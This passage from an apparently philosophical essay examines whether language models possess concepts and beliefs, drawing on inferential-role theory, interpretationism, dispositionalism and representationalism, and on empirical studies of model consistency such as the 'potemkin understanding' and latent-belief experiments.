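The weights could be chosen in several ways. Doctors would probably give the inference about joints a high weight, because it separates arthritis from other painful conditions. Weights based on how often people rely on an inference in conversation would favour stiffness and pain. A psychologist might favour the inferences that best predict that someone will draw the rest, and a tester might favour whichever matter for her purpose. Quine's doubts about separating truths of meaning from truths of fact apply here too. If the two can't be separated, it is hard to see why one set of weights should be the correct one. But a graded account can tolerate some indeterminacy. The patient scores between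 0.54 and 0.8 on the three sets of weights, and someone who knew only that arthritis is an illness would score much lower on all three.

### Experts, deference and shared concepts

Timothy Williamson rejects the idea that any inference is essential to a concept. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he imagines Peter, a native English speaker who thinks that "every vixen is a vixen" implies that there are vixens. Peter also believes a theory that foxes do not exist, so he rejects the sentence. He is wrong about foxes, and perhaps about logic, but he knows what "every" and "vixen" mean.

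Williamson also cites a real expert, the logician Vann McGee, who in 1985 published a supposed counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind. People had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. McGee certainly understood "if", whether or not his counterexample succeeds.

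A defender of possession conditions can say that such experts are still inclined to make the inference but override that inclination. Williamson answers that after enough years they might lose the inclination. I find the graded account's reply more convincing, because McGee makes nearly every other inference that people make with "if".

 

On the formula, though, McGee would score slightly lower than a student who had never thought about the matter, which is absurd. We can avoid this result by distinguishing commanding an inference from accepting it. McGee can recognise an instance of modus ponens, predict that other people will accept it and explain why he does not. If these abilities count as commanding the inference, his score does not drop. A tester should likewise ask a model why it rejects an inference before marking the rejection as a failure.

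Burge's own use of the arthritis case raises a different difficulty. He imagines the same man, with the same history and the same inferences, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. Burge argues that the man has no beliefs about arthritis there, because nobody in that community has a word that means arthritis. In our community he does have such beliefs, because he defers to people who know more. His inferences are the same in both places, so they can't determine which concept he has. I think the best reply for most graded theorists is that deference settles which concept the man is using, and the score measures how well he understands it. He can then fully believe that his arthritis is painful while only partly understanding what he believes.

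Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a language model could borrow concepts in this way. In one example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. According to the argument, a model got the name the same way, so it can refer to him too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's point that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer talking about the emperor. They deny that models have any such intentions.

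Inferential role accounts also face the worry that no two people share a concept. The doctor and the patient draw different inferences from "arthritis", so if those inferences determine the concept, they have different concepts and do not disagree about whether arthritis can occur in the thigh. Harman replied that meanings are only ever similar between people, and that similar roles are enough for communication. Fodor and Lepore objected that two roles are similar only if they have some inferences in common, and that sharing an inference already requires sharing the concepts in it. A theorist can try to avoid this by comparing whole patterns of inference, or by starting from words that people apply to the same visible things. Equal scores would not show that two roles are similar, since two people could each score 0.5 by drawing opposite halves of the listed inferences.

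Experiments can partly settle how similar models' concepts are to people's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that 21 models listed similar properties for abstract concepts, but that their lists matched people's poorly. The models relied too heavily on verbal associations, and larger models did not seem to do better. But the properties that come to mind first are only a small part of a concept's inferential role. Someone who never lists "has courts" under *justice* may still draw every inference about courts correctly.

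### Definitions without use

Teachers judge whether pupils have a concept from a handful of questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for people and ask whether it works for models. People misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. A pupil who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time, so one or two good questions will reveal it. They call a smallest set of questions that is enough to judge whether someone has the concept a keystone.

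In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each valid use and 0 to each invalid one. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if every *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere, and no smaller set has this property. A model whose interpretation lies outside *F*ₕ can answer every keystone question correctly and still answer other questions wrongly. They call this failure a potemkin, after the sham villages. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then acknowledged that it did not rhyme.

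Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein shows how much depends on *F*ₕ. Every sum a person has done so far may fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. No finite list of sums rules this out. Teachers ignore the possibility because no pupil misunderstands "plus" in that way, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways models misunderstand things.

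The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers themselves judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. The models were then asked to say whether examples fit the concept, produce examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists judged whether posts from an online forum showed a given bias.

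The table gives the failure rates after a correct definition, along with incoherence scores. To measure incoherence, the researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its output was an example. They doubled the classification and incoherence figures so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Incoherence |
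|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.16 |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.03 |
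| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

An overall classification score of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified roughly 28 per cent of the examples. Incoherence scores range from 0.02 to 0.64, and the highest, GPT-4o's, means that it disagreed with itself about a third of the time. Incoherence matters because a model might apply a mistaken concept steadily, as Burge's patient does, but a model that rejects its own examples has no steady concept, at least on that occasion.

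In another test, which was automated, models answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote related questions, answered those and marked their own answers. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked this as wrong. The overall failure rate, again doubled, was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, since the test misses cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as correct.

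*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no competent person would make, but without human scores we can't tell how much of the failure is specific to models. Some of it may also reflect disagreement about the right answer, especially over whether a stranger's forum post shows "naive cynicism". The post also objects to the doubling, but it goes too far in halving all three failure rates, since the researchers say they doubled only the classification figures.

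The study also bears on how much weight each inference should get. A correct definition predicts most of a person's other inferences with a concept, so it can reasonably be given a great deal of weight when testing people. It predicted much less for these models, and adding correct classifications to the keystone did not help much. In that second test, the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten further questions correctly. This is a strict standard, because a model with an independent 90 per cent chance on each question would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time.

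### Newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, using 491 concepts from general, medical and financial questions. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. If guessing would succeed half the time, those figures correspond to incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as the overall score in 2025.

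That match may be a coincidence, because the concepts and most of the models were different. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests. Its earlier score may therefore have depended as much on the concepts tested, which included rhymes and game theory, as on the model itself. This is a reason to measure possession of each concept separately.

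Consistent models can also be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The pattern is tentative because the study covered only ten models, and some may score well on consistency because they tend to approve whatever they are shown.

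Other recent work finds that the gap between having knowledge and using it varies with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark a Llama model identified what characters knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of questions about their behaviour. On another benchmark the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points. Some of the lost performance could be recovered, so a model may be able to draw an inference that it does not draw unprompted.

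*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on thousands of definitions from an international standard, some of them subtly altered. Most models caught the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones. This is weak evidence that the models lack the concepts, because the prompt printed in the paper contains the definition without the term, and anyone might hesitate to call a definition correct without knowing what it defines.

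*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) takes up Kripke's problem with tests of ten models on arithmetic, geometry and school word problems. It concludes that the models have not mastered abstraction and recursion, the principles that let a person extend a rule to new cases without limit. The tests were deliberately narrow. On a graded account, the results show that the models lack parts of the concepts' inferential roles, but someone who thinks these principles are essential would conclude that the models lack the concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, leans towards a graded view and describes models' "understanding-in-use" as "real but uneven".

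### Whether inferences are enough for meaning

All these scores assume that the model's words mean something. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory explains how they could. A language model learns material inferences, such as the one from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", from how people use words in its training text, not from programmed rules of logic. Its training does not mark "bachelors are unmarried" as true by meaning and "brown cows are dangerous" as a claim about the world. Fodor and Lepore criticized inferential theories for being unable to distinguish these two kinds of statement, but Arai and Tsugawa, following Quine, doubt that there is a clean distinction.

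If they are right, patterns of use in the training text set the weights, and a common prejudice about brown cows could become part of a model's concept of a cow. Brandom would want more, because for him making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can hold the speaker to, and a pattern in text commits nobody to anything. Arai and Tsugawa look for this social element in training on people's rankings of replies. They also concede that a model trained only on text fits a version of inferentialism that leaves out perception and that Brandom does not accept.

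Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that inferential role cannot give a model's words meaning at all. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model follows the kind of rules Peacocke gives for "and". But an electrical circuit can follow them too, if its output is on exactly when both its inputs are on, and the circuit does not mean "and". The rules describe conjunction only if "and" joins propositions, which are true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's sentences express no propositions because the model has no intentions to express them.

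An inferential role theorist can answer that the circuit has only one small piece of a role. In a model, the sentences on either side of "and" have their own roles, connected with thousands of others, and on this theory those roles give the sentences their content. The circuit comparison does not refute this answer. It relies on the separate claim about intentions, for which Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several arguments. One is that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat, so nothing inside the model determines which is meant. But only the network's initial vector is the same for both meanings. As Arai and Tsugawa point out, models of this type later form different representations of a word in different contexts, such as "bank" in sentences about rivers and sentences about money.

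Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a stronger point when they say that any set of vectors has endlessly many interpretations. We could interpret each day name in the museum model as the following day, and the inferential relations between the names would stay the same. A theorist who wants the model's "Monday" to refer to actual Mondays therefore also needs Harman's wider roles, Block's relation to the world or Burge's deference to a community.

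## Interpretationism and dispositionalism: consistent behaviour as what belief is

Interpretationists and dispositionalists hold that the museum model believes the museum is closed on Mondays if it consistently answers, infers and acts as a believer would in enough different situations. On their view, a tester doesn't have to infer something further behind the model's consistent answers. Experiments on behaviour could then settle whether a model has a given belief, provided that they covered enough of what it does.

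### Predicting by attributing beliefs

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) started from the fact that people predict one another surprisingly well. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer calculates from its materials and the laws of nature. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as its makers intended, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent. DeVita quotes Dennett's steps for doing this from *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The observer works out which beliefs and desires the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

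In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines a Martian who knows enough physics to predict human affairs from the movements of particles. He and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. From what she says, her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and cannot understand how the Earthling managed without one. The Earthling used a pattern in what people do that the Martian has missed. She has never looked inside the Gardners' heads, and her predictions would still succeed whatever was in there, as long as the pattern held. Dennett concluded that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

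He explained in "Real Patterns" (1991) what makes such a pattern more than a convenient story. Data contain a pattern if they can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. Suppose a tester has a thousand yes-or-no answers from the museum model. Recording them all takes 1,000 bits, one per answer. She could instead write "it answers as if the museum were closed on Mondays" and list the exceptions. Listing two exceptions adds about 20 bits to the rule, and listing a hundred adds about 465. If five hundred exceptions are scattered at random, listing them takes nearly as many bits as the original record, and there is no pattern. By this measure, a belief can be a real feature of the model's behaviour even if one answer in ten goes against it.

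On this view, two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and so make different predictions. Dennett accepted that there might then be no deeper fact about which of them had found the subject's real beliefs. Such ties should be rare when the record of behaviour is long and varied, but anyone who thinks that a belief is either there or not will dislike the idea that they can happen.

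In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Successful prediction is therefore both necessary and sufficient for belief, though "sufficiently well" sets no exact standard. Interpretationism attributes beliefs and desires together because neither predicts anything alone. This joint attribution is its main advance on philosophical behaviourism, the older view that each mental state is a tendency to behave in certain ways. Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm pointed out in the 1950s that a belief leads to no particular behaviour unless the believer also wants certain things.

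More than one combination of beliefs and desires can explain any single action. If the model sends a tourist to the museum on a Monday, when it is closed, it may want to help and think the museum is open, or it may want to spoil her trip and know that it is closed. The rest of its behaviour can distinguish these hypotheses. A model that wanted to spoil her trip would also send her to the wrong railway platform and to restaurants that have shut down. If its other travel advice is good, the hypothesis of an honest mistake predicts more of its behaviour.

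### Belief as a matter of the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar position by way of dispositions. He argues that whether something has a belief depends entirely on readily observed facts about it, not on its brain states or the details of its cognitive machinery. In his example, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to call them hideous if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of the taste of a friend who wears them.

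All these dispositions hold only if other things are equal, since a tactful person may say nothing to a friend who is proud of her purchase. No one could list every disposition that fits a belief, either. Someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous may choose to wear them because she wants to put off a suitor. Schwitzgebel thinks that ordinary speakers can recognise such cases as they come up. He compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her sociable, but her extraversion consists in how she tends to act, think and feel, so a being with a completely different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

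Dispositionalists still need a way to decide which dispositions go with which belief. A person who thinks the museum is closed on Mondays and a person who thinks its front door is stuck on Mondays will both stay away, so the same disposition can fit different beliefs. In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) offers interpretationism as an account of the beliefs that people attribute to one another in daily life, which he distinguishes from the inner states that some cognitive scientists posit. In a later reply to Krzysztof Posłajko, Curry argues that dispositionalists need interpretationism to tell one belief from another, unless they appeal to inner workings. On his combined view, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. The combination is sensible, because a tester who groups the model's responses under one belief is already interpreting them.

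One of Schwitzgebel's three arguments for defining belief by dispositions rather than by the machinery beneath them appeals to intuition. He imagines an alien, with machinery as unlike ours as possible, that recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It utters a sentence containing a word it regularly uses for dungarees and another it uses for things it finds ugly, and it would buy a pair only as a joke. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people would say the alien believes the dungarees are hideous. They would also say that a being with our machinery, but no tendency to avoid dungarees, criticise them or feel anything about them, lacks that belief.

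Schwitzgebel's pragmatic argument is about what the word "belief" is for. Suppose Trina believes that dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but different internal machinery, so philosophers say he only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan share, because that is what matters when choosing a birthday present for either of them. They would also use this word for new acquaintances, whose machinery they know nothing about. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word, or should be. He also argues on scientific grounds that a general theory of belief should not depend on how human brains happen to work if it is to apply to aliens or AI systems.

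The dispute depends on the pragmatic argument, which shows that people need a word for the shared pattern, but not that "belief" is that word. People also needed a word for yellow, heavy, shiny metal, and "gold" turned out to name a chemical element that fool's gold does not contain. Superficialists answer that belief is more like extraversion than like gold. A jeweller who learns from a chemist that her ring is fool's gold has lost something she cared about. It is much harder to say what anyone would lose if a scan showed that a friend's beliefs had unusual machinery behind them, while everything the friend would say, do and feel stayed the same.

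Schwitzgebel's alien is less useful for thinking about language models than it may seem, because the alien feels revulsion. He counts conscious experiences as part of the surface, along with behaviour and inference. He can therefore say that a completely paralysed person still has beliefs, which would be hard to say if belief were only a matter of outward behaviour. But his view also implies that something with no experiences would be at best an in-between case of believing.

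Schwitzgebel expects no early agreement about which AI systems are conscious, so he proposes a second term, "belief\*", for belief without any commitment to consciousness. He predicts that people will forget the asterisk and just say "belief". A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and frequently says things that fit with this when it is relevant to something else, such as the answer to a different question. These conditions describe a consistency test, and on this account a model that passes a thorough enough test has the belief\* rather than merely showing signs of it.

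Even theorists who look only at behaviour disagree about which behaviour counts. Schwitzgebel notes that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in a shared world, a robot might believe things but a model that only produces text never could. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, holds that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour, and that a bare model has no beliefs. It represents how words are distributed in human language and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot does behave, but Shanahan would still add caveats before saying that it believes something, though fewer as the systems become more sophisticated. There would therefore be a stronger case for attributing belief to a museum model that books taxis than to one that only chats about opening hours.

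### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

Pure interpretationists hold that a system's beliefs depend only on what it does and would do in its surroundings. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a figure made of solid balsa wood. If it could act and react in every way like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, on a purely behavioural view it would believe that they are hideous. Such a figure is physically impossible, but the implication still holds because the view is about what belief is.

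Supplemented interpretationists agree that a believer's behaviour must fit the beliefs attributed to it, but they add a further condition. They may require that the behaviour come from the right sort of inner process, to exclude the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a stored list. Others may require consciousness or, like Davidson, a history of dealing with the things the beliefs are about. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for inner representations as well as dispositions to act. They asked whether the models of that time produced outputs stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They found that behaviour in games suggested plans of the right kind, but they did not consider the data decisive.

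A supplement can work as a defeater or as an entry requirement. If it is a defeater, a tester can attribute a belief on the basis of fitting behaviour unless something overturns the attribution. She may then say that the museum model believes the museum is closed on Mondays until somebody finds the stored list. If it is an entry requirement, she must show that the condition holds before she attributes any belief. If the requirement were consciousness, she could not attribute any belief, because there is no agreed test for it.

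Each supplement also weakens the original argument for the view. Dennett's Earthling predicted the Gardners' behaviour without knowing anything about their inner processes, their consciousness or how they learned what wine is. Anyone who adds one of these conditions has to explain why it matters to belief if the pattern and the predictions would be the same without it.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers avoids choosing between these positions. He grants that interpretationism is very controversial and that most philosophers do not think being interpretable in the right way is sufficient for belief. He uses the interpretationist's definition of belief to define *quasi-belief* instead. A system has a quasi-belief that the museum is closed on Mondays if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing this. An interpretation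 qualifies, roughly, if it makes sense of the system's behaviour and helps to predict more of it accurately in a wide range of cases. Quasi-desires work the same way.

The definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief, whether it involves any mental state, and whether the system is conscious. Quasi-beliefs can still be used to explain behaviour, as beliefs are. If a model quasi-believes that a certain answer would help most, and quasi-desires to help, then other things being equal it will give that answer. The term does not imply that models have only an imitation of belief, since an interpretationist can say that every quasi-belief is a belief and that people have quasi-beliefs too.

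A critic might object that models are too erratic even for this. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to begin. A model whose answers about one subject are inconsistent lacks quasi-beliefs on that subject but keeps the ones it has on others. He judges from experience with current models that the consistent core is large enough to support many quasi-beliefs. He is right about what interpretation needs, since people who contradict themselves about religion may still have clear beliefs about bus times. But the size of the core is an empirical question, and general experience is a poor way to answer it.

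Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that quasi-belief is a very useful notion. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs invert at once, and Congdon thinks that something so easily displaced is a prediction suited to its context rather than a psychological state. But by definition, attributing a quasi-belief must help predict the model's behaviour in a wide range of cases. If the villain still plans his museum robbery for a Monday because nobody will be in the galleries, the quasi-belief about opening hours has survived the change of character. Where a quasi-belief does not survive, Congdon is right that attributing it to the model in general would predict little.

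### One number behind sixteen responses

In one experiment, Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from some of its answers and predicted the rest, which comes close to applying Goldstein and Lederman's formula directly. The cases came from kidney disease, Werewolf and social science, with 16 prompts for each.

In one Werewolf case, the model sees what a player called Alex can see and does not know whether another player, Jamie, is a werewolf. In three prompts it judges how likely this is, by giving a probability, choosing a phrase on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and picking one of five ranges. In another, it says whether it would eliminate Jamie in the last vote of the game. The other twelve prompts present the same decision in three framings, each at four levels of caution. At one level, the model is told in the first framing to eliminate Jamie if the probability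 is at least 20 per cent. In the second, it considers a bet that wins four points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses one if not. In the third, it is told to assume that sparing a werewolf is four times as bad as eliminating an innocent player. An agent who only wanted the best average result would make the same decision in all three framings.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that the sixteen responses to a case depend on one hidden number, *z*, which runs from 0 to 1 and represents the model's degree of belief that Jamie is a werewolf. They assume that the model's stated probabilities scatter around *z*, and that each decision to act becomes more likely as *z* rises. They also assume that the responses are independent of one another once *z* is fixed, so any correlation between them must be due to *z*. If a model used one impression of Jamie to vote and another to bet, no single number would predict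 both.

For decisions, the equation is

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and the odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. The numbers *α* and *β* are fixed for each prompt, and *β* must be positive. If *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, the same equation becomes

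odds of acting = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)^*β*

So *t* is the model's threshold, and *β* measures how sharply it switches from one choice to the other. With a threshold of 0.2, the equation gives these chances of acting:

| Degree of belief *z* | *β* = 1 | *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 98% |

A perfectly decisive agent would have an extremely high *β*. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' choices were very noisy, and these models became only slightly more likely to act as *z* rose. Stronger models came closer to consistently acting whenever *z* passed a threshold.

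The researchers estimated *α*, *β* and the other fixed quantities from one set of cases. On new cases they inferred *z* from the three reports of likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. The ranking scores of 80 to 95 per cent for the most capable of the nine models are the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (the concordance index). For these models, the predictions also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in each model's responses (R-squared). Adding a second hidden number, or letting the curves bend more freely, brought no detectable improvement.

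A model's decisions may draw on evidence that *z* leaves out. If so, then among patients with the same inferred *z*, those the model chooses to screen would have kidney disease more often than those it does not. Smolin and Wilder looked for such leftover information and found little in the capable models, on average less than 5 per cent in relative terms.

They also made prediction harder by testing the equations on new kinds of decision. In one test they fitted the equations to two of the three framings and predicted responses to the third. In another they fitted them to two subjects, such as Werewolf and kidney disease, and predicted decisions in the third. In a combined test, both the framing and the subject were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly, with an R-squared of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Accuracy dropped considerably for weaker models.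 An interpretationist should give these results more weight than the main ones, because anyone who attributes a belief expects it to predict responses in untested situations.

The best models also reported their own degree of belief well. A single stated probability gave the researchers over 90 per cent of the predictive success they got from using all the other responses. In weaker models the stated probability predicted less well, and the thresholds moved when the framing changed. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have one degree of belief behind their answers, but not in the form of a probability that they apply consistently. On that reading, a model that states 60 per cent and then acts as if the figure were 30 does not necessarily have two different degrees of belief.

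To see how beliefs shift during reasoning, the researchers extended the experiment in which about half the variation in stated probabilities was associated with the preceding reasoning. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases per subject 20 times, and gave all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Responses generally predicted others that followed the same piece of reasoning better than those that followed a different one, but prediction across different pieces of reasoning was still better than chance in most cases. An interpretationist can compare these runs to people who know the same facts and reach somewhat different conclusions after thinking them over. The result also raises the question of whether the model or a single run of it holds the belief.

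The study provides little evidence about inference. Every prompt in a Werewolf case concerns whether Jamie is a werewolf, or what to do about it. None covers what else would be true if Jamie were one, such as whether a player who keeps defending Jamie is probably a werewolf too. The museum model's table included rewordings and actions, which Smolin and Wilder cover thoroughly. It also included the closed day that follows from a date and a calendar, and their experiment has no counterpart to that. A model could have a steady degree of belief about each of many yes-or-no questions and still fail to connect any two of them.

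The models also read about each patient or game in the prompt, so the experiment tests opinions they form on the spot, not beliefs from training. Smolin and Wilder mention that they studied only single decisions. Models might behave less predictably over a long task, where they have to act on the same belief at several stages.

### Thermostats and other simple believers

A program of a few lines could outdo every model in the kidney part of this experiment. It would calculate a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, report the figure when asked, and recommend screening whenever the figure passed the threshold in the instructions. That figure would perfectly predict all the program's responses, but few people would say that the program believes anything about the patient.

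This is an instance of an old objection to interpretationism, that it attributes beliefs to too many things. A thermostat switches on the heating as if it thought the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. DeVita objects that taking the intentional stance means crediting the chess computer Deep Blue with knowing how to play chess, when it may only be processing data about positions, and crediting a robot vacuum cleaner with wanting to survey a flat for dust. Goldstein and Lederman's wording makes these attributions hard to avoid, because the hypothesis that the thermostat believes the room is cold predicts its behaviour very well.

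In one of his two replies, Dennett imagined someone attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already, so the attribution gains nothing. The thermostat is similar, because "it switches on below 18 degrees" predicts everything it does. The sufficiency clause in the formula should therefore include a comparison, so that a system has beliefs only if attributing them predicts its behaviour better than any equally simple description that leaves them out. The kidney program fails this condition, since its few lines of code are such a description. Nobody has such a description of a language model that assesses patients, votes in Werewolf and forecasts experiments.

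Dennett's other reply concerns content. Nothing in the thermostat's behaviour makes its "belief" one about temperature or rooms, because the same device would regulate speed if it were connected to a car's engine and speedometer instead of a boiler and thermometer. If it could detect cold in more ways, detect open windows and order fuel, fewer interpretations would fit, until it would need considerable rebuilding to do any other job. Dennett saw no point in this progression at which real belief suddenly begins. He was willing to grant the thermostat a belief of the most minimal kind, provided this was understood to mean very little.

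Deep Blue is a better example for the critics, because it has no short description and its opponents did well to treat it as wanting to win. But DeVita's contrast between processing data and pondering moves assumes that a system cannot ponder moves by processing data. A human player's neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals, and nobody takes this to show that she isn't thinking about her bishop. Critics who think a chess computer's inner workings rule out belief have to say which feature rules it out. DeVita would rather describe models without psychological terms, and replaces belief with a "B-state", in which a query draws on a store of information to produce an output with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids saying too much about the model's mind, but it doesn't help us predict how the model will vote or bet, which was the reason to attribute a belief to it.

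Chalmers accepts that even very simple systems have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape, and he can accept this because he does not claim that the vacuum cleaner believes it. Congdon replies that the notion then leaves out what people want to know. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s that turned its users' remarks into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to hear more about them, and Congdon feels that ELIZA and a current model differ in kind. The consistency test does separate the two, though. When asked whether a school class can visit a museum on a Monday, ELIZA will ask why the user is interested in schools. Its behaviour has almost no pattern that a belief about museums could describe, so the difference between the two systems may be enormous even if it is one of degree.

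None of these replies helps with a system whose behaviour is as varied as a person's but whose insides seem wrong for a believer. A printed guidebook gets the museum's opening hours right because somebody wrote them down, and a critic may think of a language model as an enormous guidebook. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a view of this kind, on which even new text can inherit its meaning from what people originally wrote. They then argue that the view faces a problem when models produce text with new reference, which is difficult to trace back to any human author. But if the critic is right about the insides, and the model's behaviour still fits the beliefs we attribute to it in every situation anyone could devise, a pure interpretationist must say that the enormous guidebook believes what it prints, just as she must say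 it of the balsa-wood figure. Anyone who finds this incredible must add a further condition for belief, one that concerns what is inside the system.

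## Representationalism: consistency counts only if an inner state produces it

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a look-up machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour without working anything out. Its programmers have listed every conversation that fits into an hour and kept those in which one side's replies are sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster.

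This machine could get all eight museum questions right. It would turn the school class away on 19 October and book the taxi for Thursday. But each answer comes from a separate entry. If an engineer altered the taxi entry so that the taxi came on Monday, the machine would still turn the class away. A person who learned that the museum now opens on Mondays would change both answers, because she reached them from the same belief. The machine has no single state that produces both answers. They agree only because the programmers made them agree, so representationalists deny that the machine believes anything about the museum.

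### Could the table exist?

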